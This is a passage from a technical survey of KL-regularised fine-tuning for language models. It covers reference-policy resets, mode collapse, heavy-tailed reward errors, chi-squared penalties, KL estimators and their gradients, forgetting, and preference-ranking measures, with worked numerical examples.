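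Smaller policy steps avoid this. If each round moves the policy only a fraction η of the way in log-odds, the distance shrinks as long as η is below 2β/(1+β). This limit is 0.18 at β = 0.1 and 0.002 at β = 0.001, so with a weak penalty, the reward model must be updated after much smaller changes in the policy.

### Fixed and moving references

IRFT keeps the same reference policy throughout, while SPIN replaces it with the latest policy in each iteration. If the reward r stayed the same, every reset would multiply the policy by exp(r/β) again. Starting from π₀, the policy after n rounds would be

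π_n ∝ π₀ exp(n r/β)

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the reward stays the same, the policy after n rounds is the optimal policy for a single round with coefficient β/n. In the three-response example with R/β = 1, y₃ would have a probability of 0.576 after one round, 0.787 after two and 0.987 after five. When the reward differs from round to round, the rewards add up in the exponent, including any errors they share.

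Resetting the reference policy helps when the reward is learned, because it lets the policy reach the expert. In the two-response example at β = 5, a fixed reference policy with fresh negatives keeps the first response's probability at 0.28. SPIN with exact minimisation raises it to 0.30 after one iteration, 0.62 after five and 0.75 after ten, approaching 0.80. For β below 0.5, however, the same resets make SPIN's errors grow.

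One experiment in the tutorial is consistent with this risk. Zeng and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model that had been fine-tuned on UltraChat and scored 5.37 on MT-Bench. SPIN raised the score to 6.16 in its first iteration, but the score fell to 3.29 in the second. Their IRL method, whose objective keeps a fixed reference policy, reached 6.33 and then 6.60. The IRL method also trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, so the reference policy may not explain the difference. In the original SPIN experiments, by contrast, the MT-Bench score rose over three iterations.

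### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the best policy as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and their normalised product is the closed-form policy. Training is then variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for one close to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole trajectories. A larger β weakens the evidence, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accordingly describes a strong penalty as a modest update.

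Its main practical benefit is to separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Rejection sampling can even sample from the target without training. It draws a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward. In the three-response example at R/β = 2, it always keeps y₃ and keeps the others 13.5% of the time. Of the responses kept, 78.7% are y₃, as in the table. Comparing a trained policy with these samples would show whether a bad result comes from the target or from the training.

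Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without the KL term makes a model degenerate, whereas methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning, including SFT, work well. This is a good argument for the KL term, but the reward is still needed because it is part of the target distribution. Without it, the best policy would be the reference policy.

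They also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The best policies do follow this pattern when the rewards of the reference policy's samples are normally distributed. If the standard deviation of those rewards is s, the best policy's average reward is s²/β higher than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is s²/(2β²), so the gain in reward is s√(2 KL). Training would show the same pattern if it passed close to the best policies for decreasing values of β.

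The Bayesian account describes the policy step for a given reward, but it fits the whole procedure of learning from demonstrations less well. The reward serves as the evidence, and training chooses it so that the posterior matches the demonstrations. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. With the linear loss and an unlimited reward, the prior has no influence on any response that appears in the data, even when there are few demonstrations. With the Bradley–Terry loss and fresh negatives, the prior keeps a weight of β/(1+β) regardless of the amount of data.

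### Mode collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same closed form. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, times as likely. The worse response still has a positive probability, but in practice it would never be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues define collapse more usefully, by whether all the good responses remain likely.

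Two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If a verifier gives every correct solution a reward of 1, and the reference policy produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between correct ones.

If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in rewards divided by the difference in reference log-probabilities. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had 1.0 and −5.95. The formula gives β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As the formula predicts, the policy gave a higher probability to the first response at β = 0.15 and to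 the second at β = 0.10.

Reversing the divergence in the penalty, to KL(π_ref ‖ π), makes the solution less concentrated but doesn't remove either problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example with R/β = 100, y₁ and y₂ each have a probability of 0.3%, compared with about e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the usual order. Responses with equal rewards still have the same probability ratio as in the reference policy.

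GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, MARA, picks an anchor z, the response most likely under the reference policy among those whose reward passes a threshold. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

R(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

In the closed form, π_ref(y) cancels, so all these responses become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and diversity with both language models and models that generate molecules. The cancellation also removes the reference policy's bias towards natural wording among the responses that pass, so the reward itself has to penalise awkward text.

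*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective, which the KL term only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward r(o) by p(o), the policy's probability of producing it. If the gradient treats this scaled reward as fixed, as REINFORCE does, the average step is Σ r(o) ∇ log p(o). For positive rewards, this trains the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The KL term is then not needed to prevent collapse and only keeps the policy near the reference.

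These analyses assume a fixed reward. A discriminator that keeps training lowers the reward of any response that the policy produces too often, which counteracts collapse. In the two-response example at β = 0.001, the policy's probability for one response settles at 0.7996 if the reward model keeps up with the policy, but rises almost to 1 if the reward model trains only once. A small β therefore threatens diversity more in single-round RFT, or in reinforcement learning with a verifier, than in GAD, provided that the discriminator keeps up, which is harder when β is small.

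### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A learned reward is never exactly right, and the KL penalty is often used to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely. The paper treats the measured reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the reference policy, but their true utility can be no better than before training.

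For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy, for every t above 1. One response in a million then has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 2,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time gains about 20 in average reward, at a divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy can get the same gain by giving responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is then only 0.00015 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, a policy that gave errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

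When the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the closed-form policy does not exist. Strictly, this cannot happen when response length is capped, because the set of possible responses is then finite, but a reward can still behave in much the same way over the range that matters.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. They note, however, that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

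Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and a smaller one based on Pythia-1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat were roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They acknowledge that training might not find the catastrophic policies even with heavy tails, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

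Some rewards learned from demonstrations are bounded by construction, such as those in RARO and VARL, which lie between 0 and 1. The ideal Bradley–Terry score log(π_E/π) has no upper limit, but it is light-tailed. The average of π_E/π over the policy's own samples is 1, so the score can exceed t in at most a fraction e⁻ᵗ of them. Any heavy tail in a learned version of this score would have to come from the discriminator's errors.

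Even with light tails, the penalty may not improve the result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites evidence that, at the same KL divergence, training with an explicit penalty gives a higher measured reward but no higher true reward than training without one. Stopping training at a chosen divergence works about as well.

### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty and add a second one, the chi-squared divergence. With w(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), it is

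D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E[(w(y) − 1)²], with y sampled from π_ref

The argument for this measure is that it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. Suppose the reward model has a root-mean-square error e on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most e√(1 + 2D). In the heavy-tail example, the policy raised the total probability of some responses from one in a million to 1%. The KL divergence was only 0.08, but 1 + 2D was 101, so the average error could be about ten times e.

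The KL penalty allows w to be as large as about exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. Adding the chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient reduces this limit to the order of 1 + R/β. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives R to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples, and gives 0 to everything else. At R/β = 20, the best policy under KL alone produces that response 99.8% of the time. With both penalties, the response is about 18 times as likely as under the reference policy, which is less than once in 50,000 samples.

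Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, χPO, by replacing log w in the DPO loss with w + log w and clipping the result. They prove that the number of preference pairs χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. For DPO, the number depends on how well the data cover every policy under consideration. Setting β to get the best guarantee for χPO still requires knowing how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, which is usually unknown.

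The theorem assumes human preferences between two samples from the reference policy, so it doesn't apply directly to pairs of a demonstration and a policy sample. A strict limit on w could also hinder imitation. Raising a demonstration's log-probability from −120 to −110, as in the earlier numerical example, makes it 22,000 times as likely. This requires an R/β of about 10 with the KL penalty, but about 22,000 with the chi-squared penalty. Both penalties depend only on the ratio w, so neither can distinguish a good demonstration that the reference policy would rarely generate from a reward-model error on an equally unlikely response.

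## Estimating and setting the KL penalty in practice

Real training runs estimate the KL penalty from a few sampled responses, whereas the previous section treated it as exactly computable. Several popular implementations estimate the divergence correctly but use the gradient of a different quantity. The same value of β can also mean very different things in two papers.

### Three estimators of one divergence

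KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) over every response the policy could write, and there are far too many to list. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a single sampled response gives an estimate. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position can reduce the noise, but this takes a lot of memory, and the prefixes are still samples.

For a sampled token, let ρ be the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's, π_ref/π. Practitioners use three estimators, usually under the names that John Schulman gave them in a blog post:

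k₁ = −log ρ

k₂ = ½ (log ρ)²

k₃ = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k₁ is the log-ratio itself. It can be negative for a single token, although the divergence never is, whereas k₂ and k₃ are never negative. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B:

| | Token A | Token B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Reference policy's probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
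| k₁ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k₂ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k₃ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144. k₁ matches it on average, and so does k₃, because its extra term, ρ − 1, averages zero over the policy's samples. For individual tokens, that term cancels most of the fluctuation in k₁. The average of k₂ is 12% too high.

AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for RLHF experiments, replaces negative values of k₁ with zero, which lowers the variance of the estimate but biases it, according to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). In the two-token example, this would raise the average to 0.347, more than twice the true divergence.

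k₃ has a reputation as the best of the three, but its low variance depends on the policy staying reasonably close to the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, tested it on two normal distributions, where the one that supplied the samples was five times narrower than the reference. The true divergence was 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k₁ gave between 1.13 and 1.13 to two decimals, while k₃ gave between 0.66 and 0.98. A few extremely rare samples with enormous values of ρ carry much of the average of k₃, and 10,000 draws usually miss them.

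### In the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a correct gradient. When the policy changes, the average of an estimator k changes in two ways:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ log π]

E[∇k] accounts for how k changes for each token, and E[k ∇ log π] accounts for how often the policy samples each token changes. Implementations usually include only one of these terms. Older RLHF code subtracts βk from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, so it computes only E[k ∇ log π]. GRPO instead adds βk to the loss and differentiates it. Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step, so GRPO computes only E[∇k].

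Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what each estimator does when code differentiates it as a loss on fresh samples:

- k₁ gives ∇ log π, which averages zero by the zero-mean identity. The reference policy has dropped out, so the "penalty" only adds noise.
- k₂ gives log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π, which averages to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended.
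- k₃ gives (1 − π_ref/π) ∇ log π, which averages to the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

k₂ is therefore the only one of the three with the right gradient as a loss, although it is the only one with a biased value. In the reward, k₁ is the correct choice. The next table gives the average gradient on the log-odds of token A in the same example. The gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.275.

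| Estimator | In the reward | As a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.275 | 0 |
| k₂ | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| k₃ | 0.025 | 0.250 |

k₃ works particularly badly in the reward. Its average gradient there is that of KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π). Close to the reference policy, the two divergences are nearly equal, so the penalty almost disappears. Further away, the difference has no lower limit, because KL(π_ref ‖ π) grows without bound as the policy abandons a token that the reference policy uses. A penalty meant to hold the policy back can then push it away.

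k₃ as a loss is GRPO's standard penalty, so the closed-form policy π_ref exp(r/β)/Z is generally not what GRPO optimises towards. In a simulation by Tang and Munos with 100 possible responses, the policy converged instead to the optimum under the opposite divergence, β π_ref/(Λ − r), which GX-Chen and colleagues also analysed.

The k₂ and k₃ gradients are almost equal when the policy is near the reference but differ greatly when it is far away. If the policy produces a token 1,000 times as often as the reference does, k₂ multiplies that token's gradient by 6.9 and k₃ by 0.999. The k₃ multiplier never exceeds 1 for an overproduced token, so at β = 0.001 the penalty directly weights the token's gradient by at most 0.001, while GRPO's advantages are around 1. If the policy instead produces a token 100 times less often than the reference, the multipliers are −4.6 for k₂ and −99 for k₃, so one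 rare sample can cause a very large update under k₃. Liu and colleagues call this asymmetry pathological.

Most code sums a separate loss for each token in a response, which ignores how a token affects what follows. Suppose an opening word has the same probability under both models, but it leads into a passage where each of the next ten tokens has a log-ratio of 2. A token-by-token loss puts no penalty on the opening word, but the gradient of the divergence over whole responses multiplies its ∇ log π by 20. Liu and colleagues prove that k₁ in the reward and k₂ as a loss have equal gradients when a response is treated as a single action. This equality no longer holds for the whole response if code applies k₂ separately to each token.

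All these results also assume that the samples come from the current policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to reweight each form when an older policy generated them. For the token-level divergence, multiplying each token's estimate by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, then differentiating the product, suffices. Liu and colleagues say that code using the estimate as a loss usually omits this ratio.

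### What the errors cost in training

The wrong gradient does little harm when the policy barely moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics prompts, using k₃ as a loss gave about the same reward at a given divergence as using the correct gradient. They then trained the 8B model to match a 70-billion-parameter reference policy, so the two started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k₃ reduced it only slightly. Gradients for whole responses reduced it even faster than the token-level gradient.

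In a broader comparison, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers and KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Putting k₃ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. Using k₁ as a loss should have made no difference on average, but it destabilised Llama at every coefficient except 0.1 and Qwen at some of them. They suggest that the extra noise was responsible. Training was stable only with k₁ in the reward or k₃ as a loss.

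k₁ in the reward gave the better models of these two. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its accuracy was higher by 6% in relative terms on mathematics and by 19% on college science questions. With Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues credit the unbiased gradient, but the same β need not restrain the policy equally in both forms. In their runs, k₃ as a loss kept KL(π_ref ‖ π) lower, and a smaller β gave better results with either form. Part of the advantage of k₁ may therefore come from a weaker restraint, which a comparison at equal divergence could have tested. They acknowledge that their measurements of divergence and entropy don't explain the difference.

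Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 problems, and measured how much a strong KL penalty reduces accuracy. They report a coefficient of 0.5 for the 1.5B runs. The table shows average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks and on general reasoning questions.

| | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
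| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k₁ as a loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k₂ as a loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k₃ as a loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

On mathematics, using k₁ as a loss had practically the same effect as using no penalty, as the theory predicts. k₂ has the correct gradient and kept the policy closest to the reference, but it scored slightly lower than k₃ in most columns. Staying close to the reference was a disadvantage in this experiment. The 7B starting model scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. It probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form, and a strong penalty preserves this kind of behaviour too.

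### Comparing coefficients

Published coefficients span more than three orders of magnitude:

| Method or experiment | β | What β multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.1, then 5 in the last iteration | Log-ratios inside the log-sigmoid |
| IRFT, SODA | 0.1 | Log-ratios inside the log-sigmoid |
| GAD, with or without stored negatives | 0.001 | A penalty added to the GRPO loss |
| SFT followed by RLVR, a baseline for VARL | 0, 0.001 and 0.01 | A penalty towards the SFT model |
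| Shah and colleagues, fresh samples | 0.05 to 1 | A penalty in the reward or the loss |
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B model | 0.5 | A penalty in the loss |

SPIN's loss contains no separate penalty. Its β multiplies the log-ratios inside the log-sigmoid. A smaller β makes the first steps smaller but moves the final target further from the reference policy. The size of β therefore does not mean that SPIN restrains its policy 100 times as strongly as GAD.

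In a policy-gradient method, the penalty and the reward are on different scales. Suppose half the responses in a GRPO group have a fixed advantage of +1 and the other half have a fixed advantage of −1. Under the intended penalty at β = 0.001, the optimal policy changes the log-odds between a good and a bad response by 2,000 nats. Training will almost certainly end long before the policy gets that far, so the penalty hardly limits how far it moves. The learning rate, the number of steps and changes in the reward model matter much more.

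The effect of β also depends on where the penalty is applied. When the penalty is part of the reward, GRPO divides the reward and penalty by the group's standard deviation, so their relative weight stays the same. When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, GRPO divides only the reward, so the penalty's relative weight depends on how much rewards vary within the group.

Liu and colleagues propose a minimum standard deviation, such as 0.1, so that GRPO does not turn negligible differences in reward into large updates. In adversarial methods, the minimum could also limit the effect of the discriminator's errors near the end of training.

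The experiments on learning from demonstrations give little direct guidance on β. SPIN raised β to 5 in its last iteration, when the samples and reference policy also changed. Damani and colleagues compared three coefficients, but for the baseline of SFT followed by RLVR, not for VARL. The GAD ablations described earlier, by Ye and colleagues, changed the warm-up, the loss and the discriminator size, not β. A useful test would vary only β and report the divergence each run reached, because methods can be compared by divergence but not by β.

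### Training without a penalty

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL term. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO (2025), an open-source reinforcement learning system, as arguing that this lets the model explore more and removes the need to keep a reference model in memory. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did best. The penalised runs used β = 0.1, so the result may not hold for a much weaker penalty.

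The argument for a small or zero KL penalty is strongest when a reliable program checks the answers, because the reward stays accurate however much the policy changes. It is weakest with a frozen reward model, where the penalty is one of the few things that keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. GAD keeps updating its discriminator, which may be why it trains stably with a penalty close to zero.

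Even with a reliable checker, the penalty can prevent instability. In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown arithmetic problems with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of only 0.005 stabilised it, either with k₁ in the reward or with k₃ as a loss. They add that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL (2025), a recipe for long training runs, combines such resets with k₂ as a loss. They take this as evidence that the penalty still prevents overfitting in long runs.

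### Distance from the starting model and forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage abilities the model already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the damage depends closely on how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL(π₀ ‖ π) on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the fine-tuned model. Measuring this KL doesn't require data from the old tasks.

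One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. Across dozens of hyperparameter settings, GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on those benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by degrading old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

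To study the cause, they built a small problem in which a network is given a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so many different output distributions are perfectly correct. The network had also learned to classify images of clothing, and they measured how much of that it forgot. A quadratic curve in KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for both SFT and reinforcement learning. KL(π ‖ π₀) explained 93%, and measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71%.

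These are correlations, but one experiment on the digit problem changed the distance directly. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct labels lie closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off, so the result depended on the distribution the network learned rather than the algorithm used to train it.

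Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its reweighting of responses the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only correct samples raises these probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33, at a divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) of 0.51 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If all the demonstrations use the less likely correct answer, SFT reaches the same accuracy at a divergence of 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the optimal policy closest to the original model.

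None of their reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty, so their results support staying close to the starting model but don't show that this requires a penalty. Using k₃ as a loss penalises the order of the KL divergence that was the slightly better predictor of forgetting, which could help if the order matters.

They also tested whether negative examples protect old abilities, as concurrent work had proposed. On the science task, training only on the model's own correct answers caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a contrastive loss with fixed correct responses and another model's wrong answers as negatives, caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. This suggests that SPIN and similar methods may also cause forgetting, since they too train directly on demonstrations that the model did not write. But it does not test them directly, because their negatives come from the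 model itself.

GAD and RARO update the policy only on its own samples, but they may not share reinforcement learning's advantage of less forgetting. The theorem behind that advantage depends on there being many equally good policies to choose from, whereas only one policy matches an expert's distribution, and its distance from the starting model is fixed in advance. If matching that distribution is the goal, training on the policy's own samples could reduce forgetting only if it stops early or if the reward scores many different responses as equally good, as RARO's critic does when it outputs a tie. Choosing demonstrations that are already fairly likely under the starting model might help more than adjusting β.

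## Whether trained models rank preferred continuations above non-preferred ones

Li and colleagues claim that their methods raise benchmark scores. They also believe that a model trained on good responses, contrasted with its own samples, learns to recognise bad responses it has never seen. The natural test uses held-out pairs in which an annotator preferred one response, y_w, to another, y_l. Researchers apply several measures to such pairs, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

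### Four measures

The log-probability gap for a pair is

gap(π) = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

It is positive when the model is more likely to write the preferred response than the other one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive gap. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use this measure to study what preference training does, although they don't recommend it as a measure of model quality. (They are not the group behind SPIN or SODA.)

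Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which a learned reward scores the preferred response higher. With the log-ratio reward, the difference between the two scores is β(gap(π) − gap(π_ref)), where gap is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the non-preferred one. A pair therefore counts as correct if its gap is larger under π than under π_ref, even if π still gives the non-preferred response a higher probability.

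Measuring the quality of what a model writes is a separate task that requires new samples and a judge. The result is usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's responses to another's. Li and colleagues also use "win rate" for reward accuracy, which is computed without generating any text.

The table shows a reference policy and three possible results of training, each with invented gaps on the same four pairs.

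| | Gaps | Average gap | Ranking accuracy | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −20, −10, 2, 4 | −6 | 50% | |
| Model A | −15, −5, 7, 9 | −1 | 50% | 100% |
| Model B | 60, −12, −1, −1 | 11.5 | 25% | 25% |
| Model C | −25, 1, 1, 1 | −5.5 | 75% | 25% |

Model A has perfect reward accuracy but ranks no more pairs correctly than the reference policy. Model B has by far the best average gap, but only because of a single pair, and it ranks the other three incorrectly. Model C has the best ranking accuracy, yet its gap shrank or became more negative on three of the four pairs.

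None of these numbers measures how often the model would write either response. Suppose a model gives a good response with probability 0.6, a bad one with 0.3 and nonsense with 0.1. If training changes these to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, the log-probability gap between the good and bad responses rises from 0.69 to 2.20, but the model now writes mostly nonsense. The gap can also fall while the model's writing improves. If training instead moves 70% of the probability to a new, excellent response and leaves 0.1 for the good one and 0.2 for the bad one, the gap falls to −0.69.

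### The test on Anthropic-HH

Li and colleagues measured the log-probability gap on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired dialogue responses. They removed the rejected responses from the training data and treated the preferred ones as demonstrations. They trained one model each with SFT, RFT and IRFT, then computed the gap on test pairs.

The models and the 10,000 demonstrations were the same as in the RFT experiment described earlier. The starting checkpoint came from a ten-epoch SFT run on the full set of preferred responses. The peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the first two epochs and 10⁻⁷ for any further two, β was 0.1, and the maximum sequence length was 1,024 tokens. The paper describes IRFT runs only on UltraChat data, so it is unclear how many rounds of sampling the Anthropic-HH run used.

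The SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected responses, while the RFT and IRFT models gave higher probability to the preferred ones. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the contrast between demonstrations and samples, and suggest that it partly explains RFT's higher reward scores.

One strength of the test is that a trained model can't achieve a positive gap just by recognising who wrote the demonstrations. Both responses in preference data usually come from the same language model, as *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) points out.

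### Length, label noise and missing controls

Response length makes the sign of the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses hard to interpret. Annotators tend to prefer longer responses, and every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If a preferred response has 70 tokens, a rejected one has 60, and each token has a log-probability of −1.2, the gap is −12 even though the two responses are equally likely per token.

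Angelica Chen and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. On a validation set from AlpacaFarm, four well-known chat models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers divided each log-probability by the response's length, the same models ranked 53% or 54% correctly. They caution that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the corrected figures don't describe a model anyone could use. Still, the figures suggest that a negative gap after SFT may have little to do with quality.

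Length is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the methods, because all three were tested on the same pairs. Making every token a little more likely would shrink a gap of −12 but not reverse it. Length could still matter if RFT's reward model learned to favour longer responses, which is possible if the highest-scoring demonstrations were longer than average. Correcting each model's gap for length would help settle this.

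Label noise is also an unlikely cause of the reversal. Anthropic-HH records a single annotator's judgement for each pair, so many labels are uncertain. If 30% of the labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the gap, a true average gap of 10 would appear as 4. The gap would change sign only if more than half the labels were wrong. With the same 30% noise, a true ranking accuracy of 80% would appear as 62%.

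The evidence is also limited because Li and colleagues used one model size for this test and do not give the number of training runs, although they write in the paper's checklist that their plots include variance. Their discussion compares only the three trained models. Without the starting model's gap, a reader cannot tell whether SFT made the ranking worse or left it unchanged.

Besides the contrast, RFT differs from SFT in using a second network, reinforcement learning, a KL penalty and more computation. One useful control would be an SFT model at the same KL divergence from the starting checkpoint. Another would be a policy trained with the same reinforcement learning procedure on a reward for length alone. If that policy also had a positive gap, RFT's gap would not be evidence that its reward model had learned what people prefer.

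### What perfect imitation would do

A perfect imitator of preferred responses would often rank the rejected response higher. To see why, let q be the distribution from which both responses in each pair come, and let w(y) be the chance that an annotator prefers y to another response from q. A preferred response then has the distribution

π_E(y) = 2 q(y) w(y)

The 2 is there because y can be either the first or the second response in the pair. The gap for a model that matches this distribution exactly is

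log(q(y_w)/q(y_l)) + log(w(y_w)/w(y_l))

The second term reflects annotators' preferences and is usually small. If y_w beats other responses 80% of the time and y_l beats them 20% of the time, the term is log 4, or about 1.4. The first term can be many times larger. With the 12-nat disadvantage from the length example, the perfect imitator has a gap of −10.6 and ranks the pair wrongly. It still writes better than q, because it scales q's probability of each response in proportion to how often that response wins. With q as the reference policy, the imitator's log-ratio reward is β log(2w(y)), which ranks every pair by w.

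Angelica Chen and colleagues found the corresponding result in practice. When they fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred responses, ranking accuracy did not increase significantly. They attribute this to SFT giving a model no information about the relative quality of the two responses. The formula suggests that preferred responses do contain this information, but that the differences in q usually outweigh it.

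RFT could reverse the sign of the gap by overshooting the expert. With a single round of reward training, its optimal policy raises the ratio π_E/π_ref to the power 1/β. When training starts from q with β = 0.1, the value RFT used, this multiplies the 1.4 by ten, and the gap becomes −12 + 13.9 = 1.9. The experiment differs from this example in other ways, since the starting model had already learned from the preferred responses and training presumably stopped well before the optimum. Still, a positive gap from RFT and a negative one from SFT is what one would expect if RFT exaggerates the difference between preferred and ordinary responses.

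Exaggeration is useful here only to the extent that w measures something desirable. If annotators slightly favour flattering answers, the same exponent turns this into a strong preference, and the gap on held-out pairs from the same annotators would still improve.

### Reward accuracy on UltraFeedback

Li and colleagues also tested the log-ratio reward on a larger model. They used LoRA to fine-tune zephyr-7b on UltraChat demonstrations, then measured reward accuracy on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset they had not used for training.

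| | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 42.6% |
| SPIN (IRFT with one round of sampling) | 42.8% |
| IRFT with five rounds of sampling | 55.6% |

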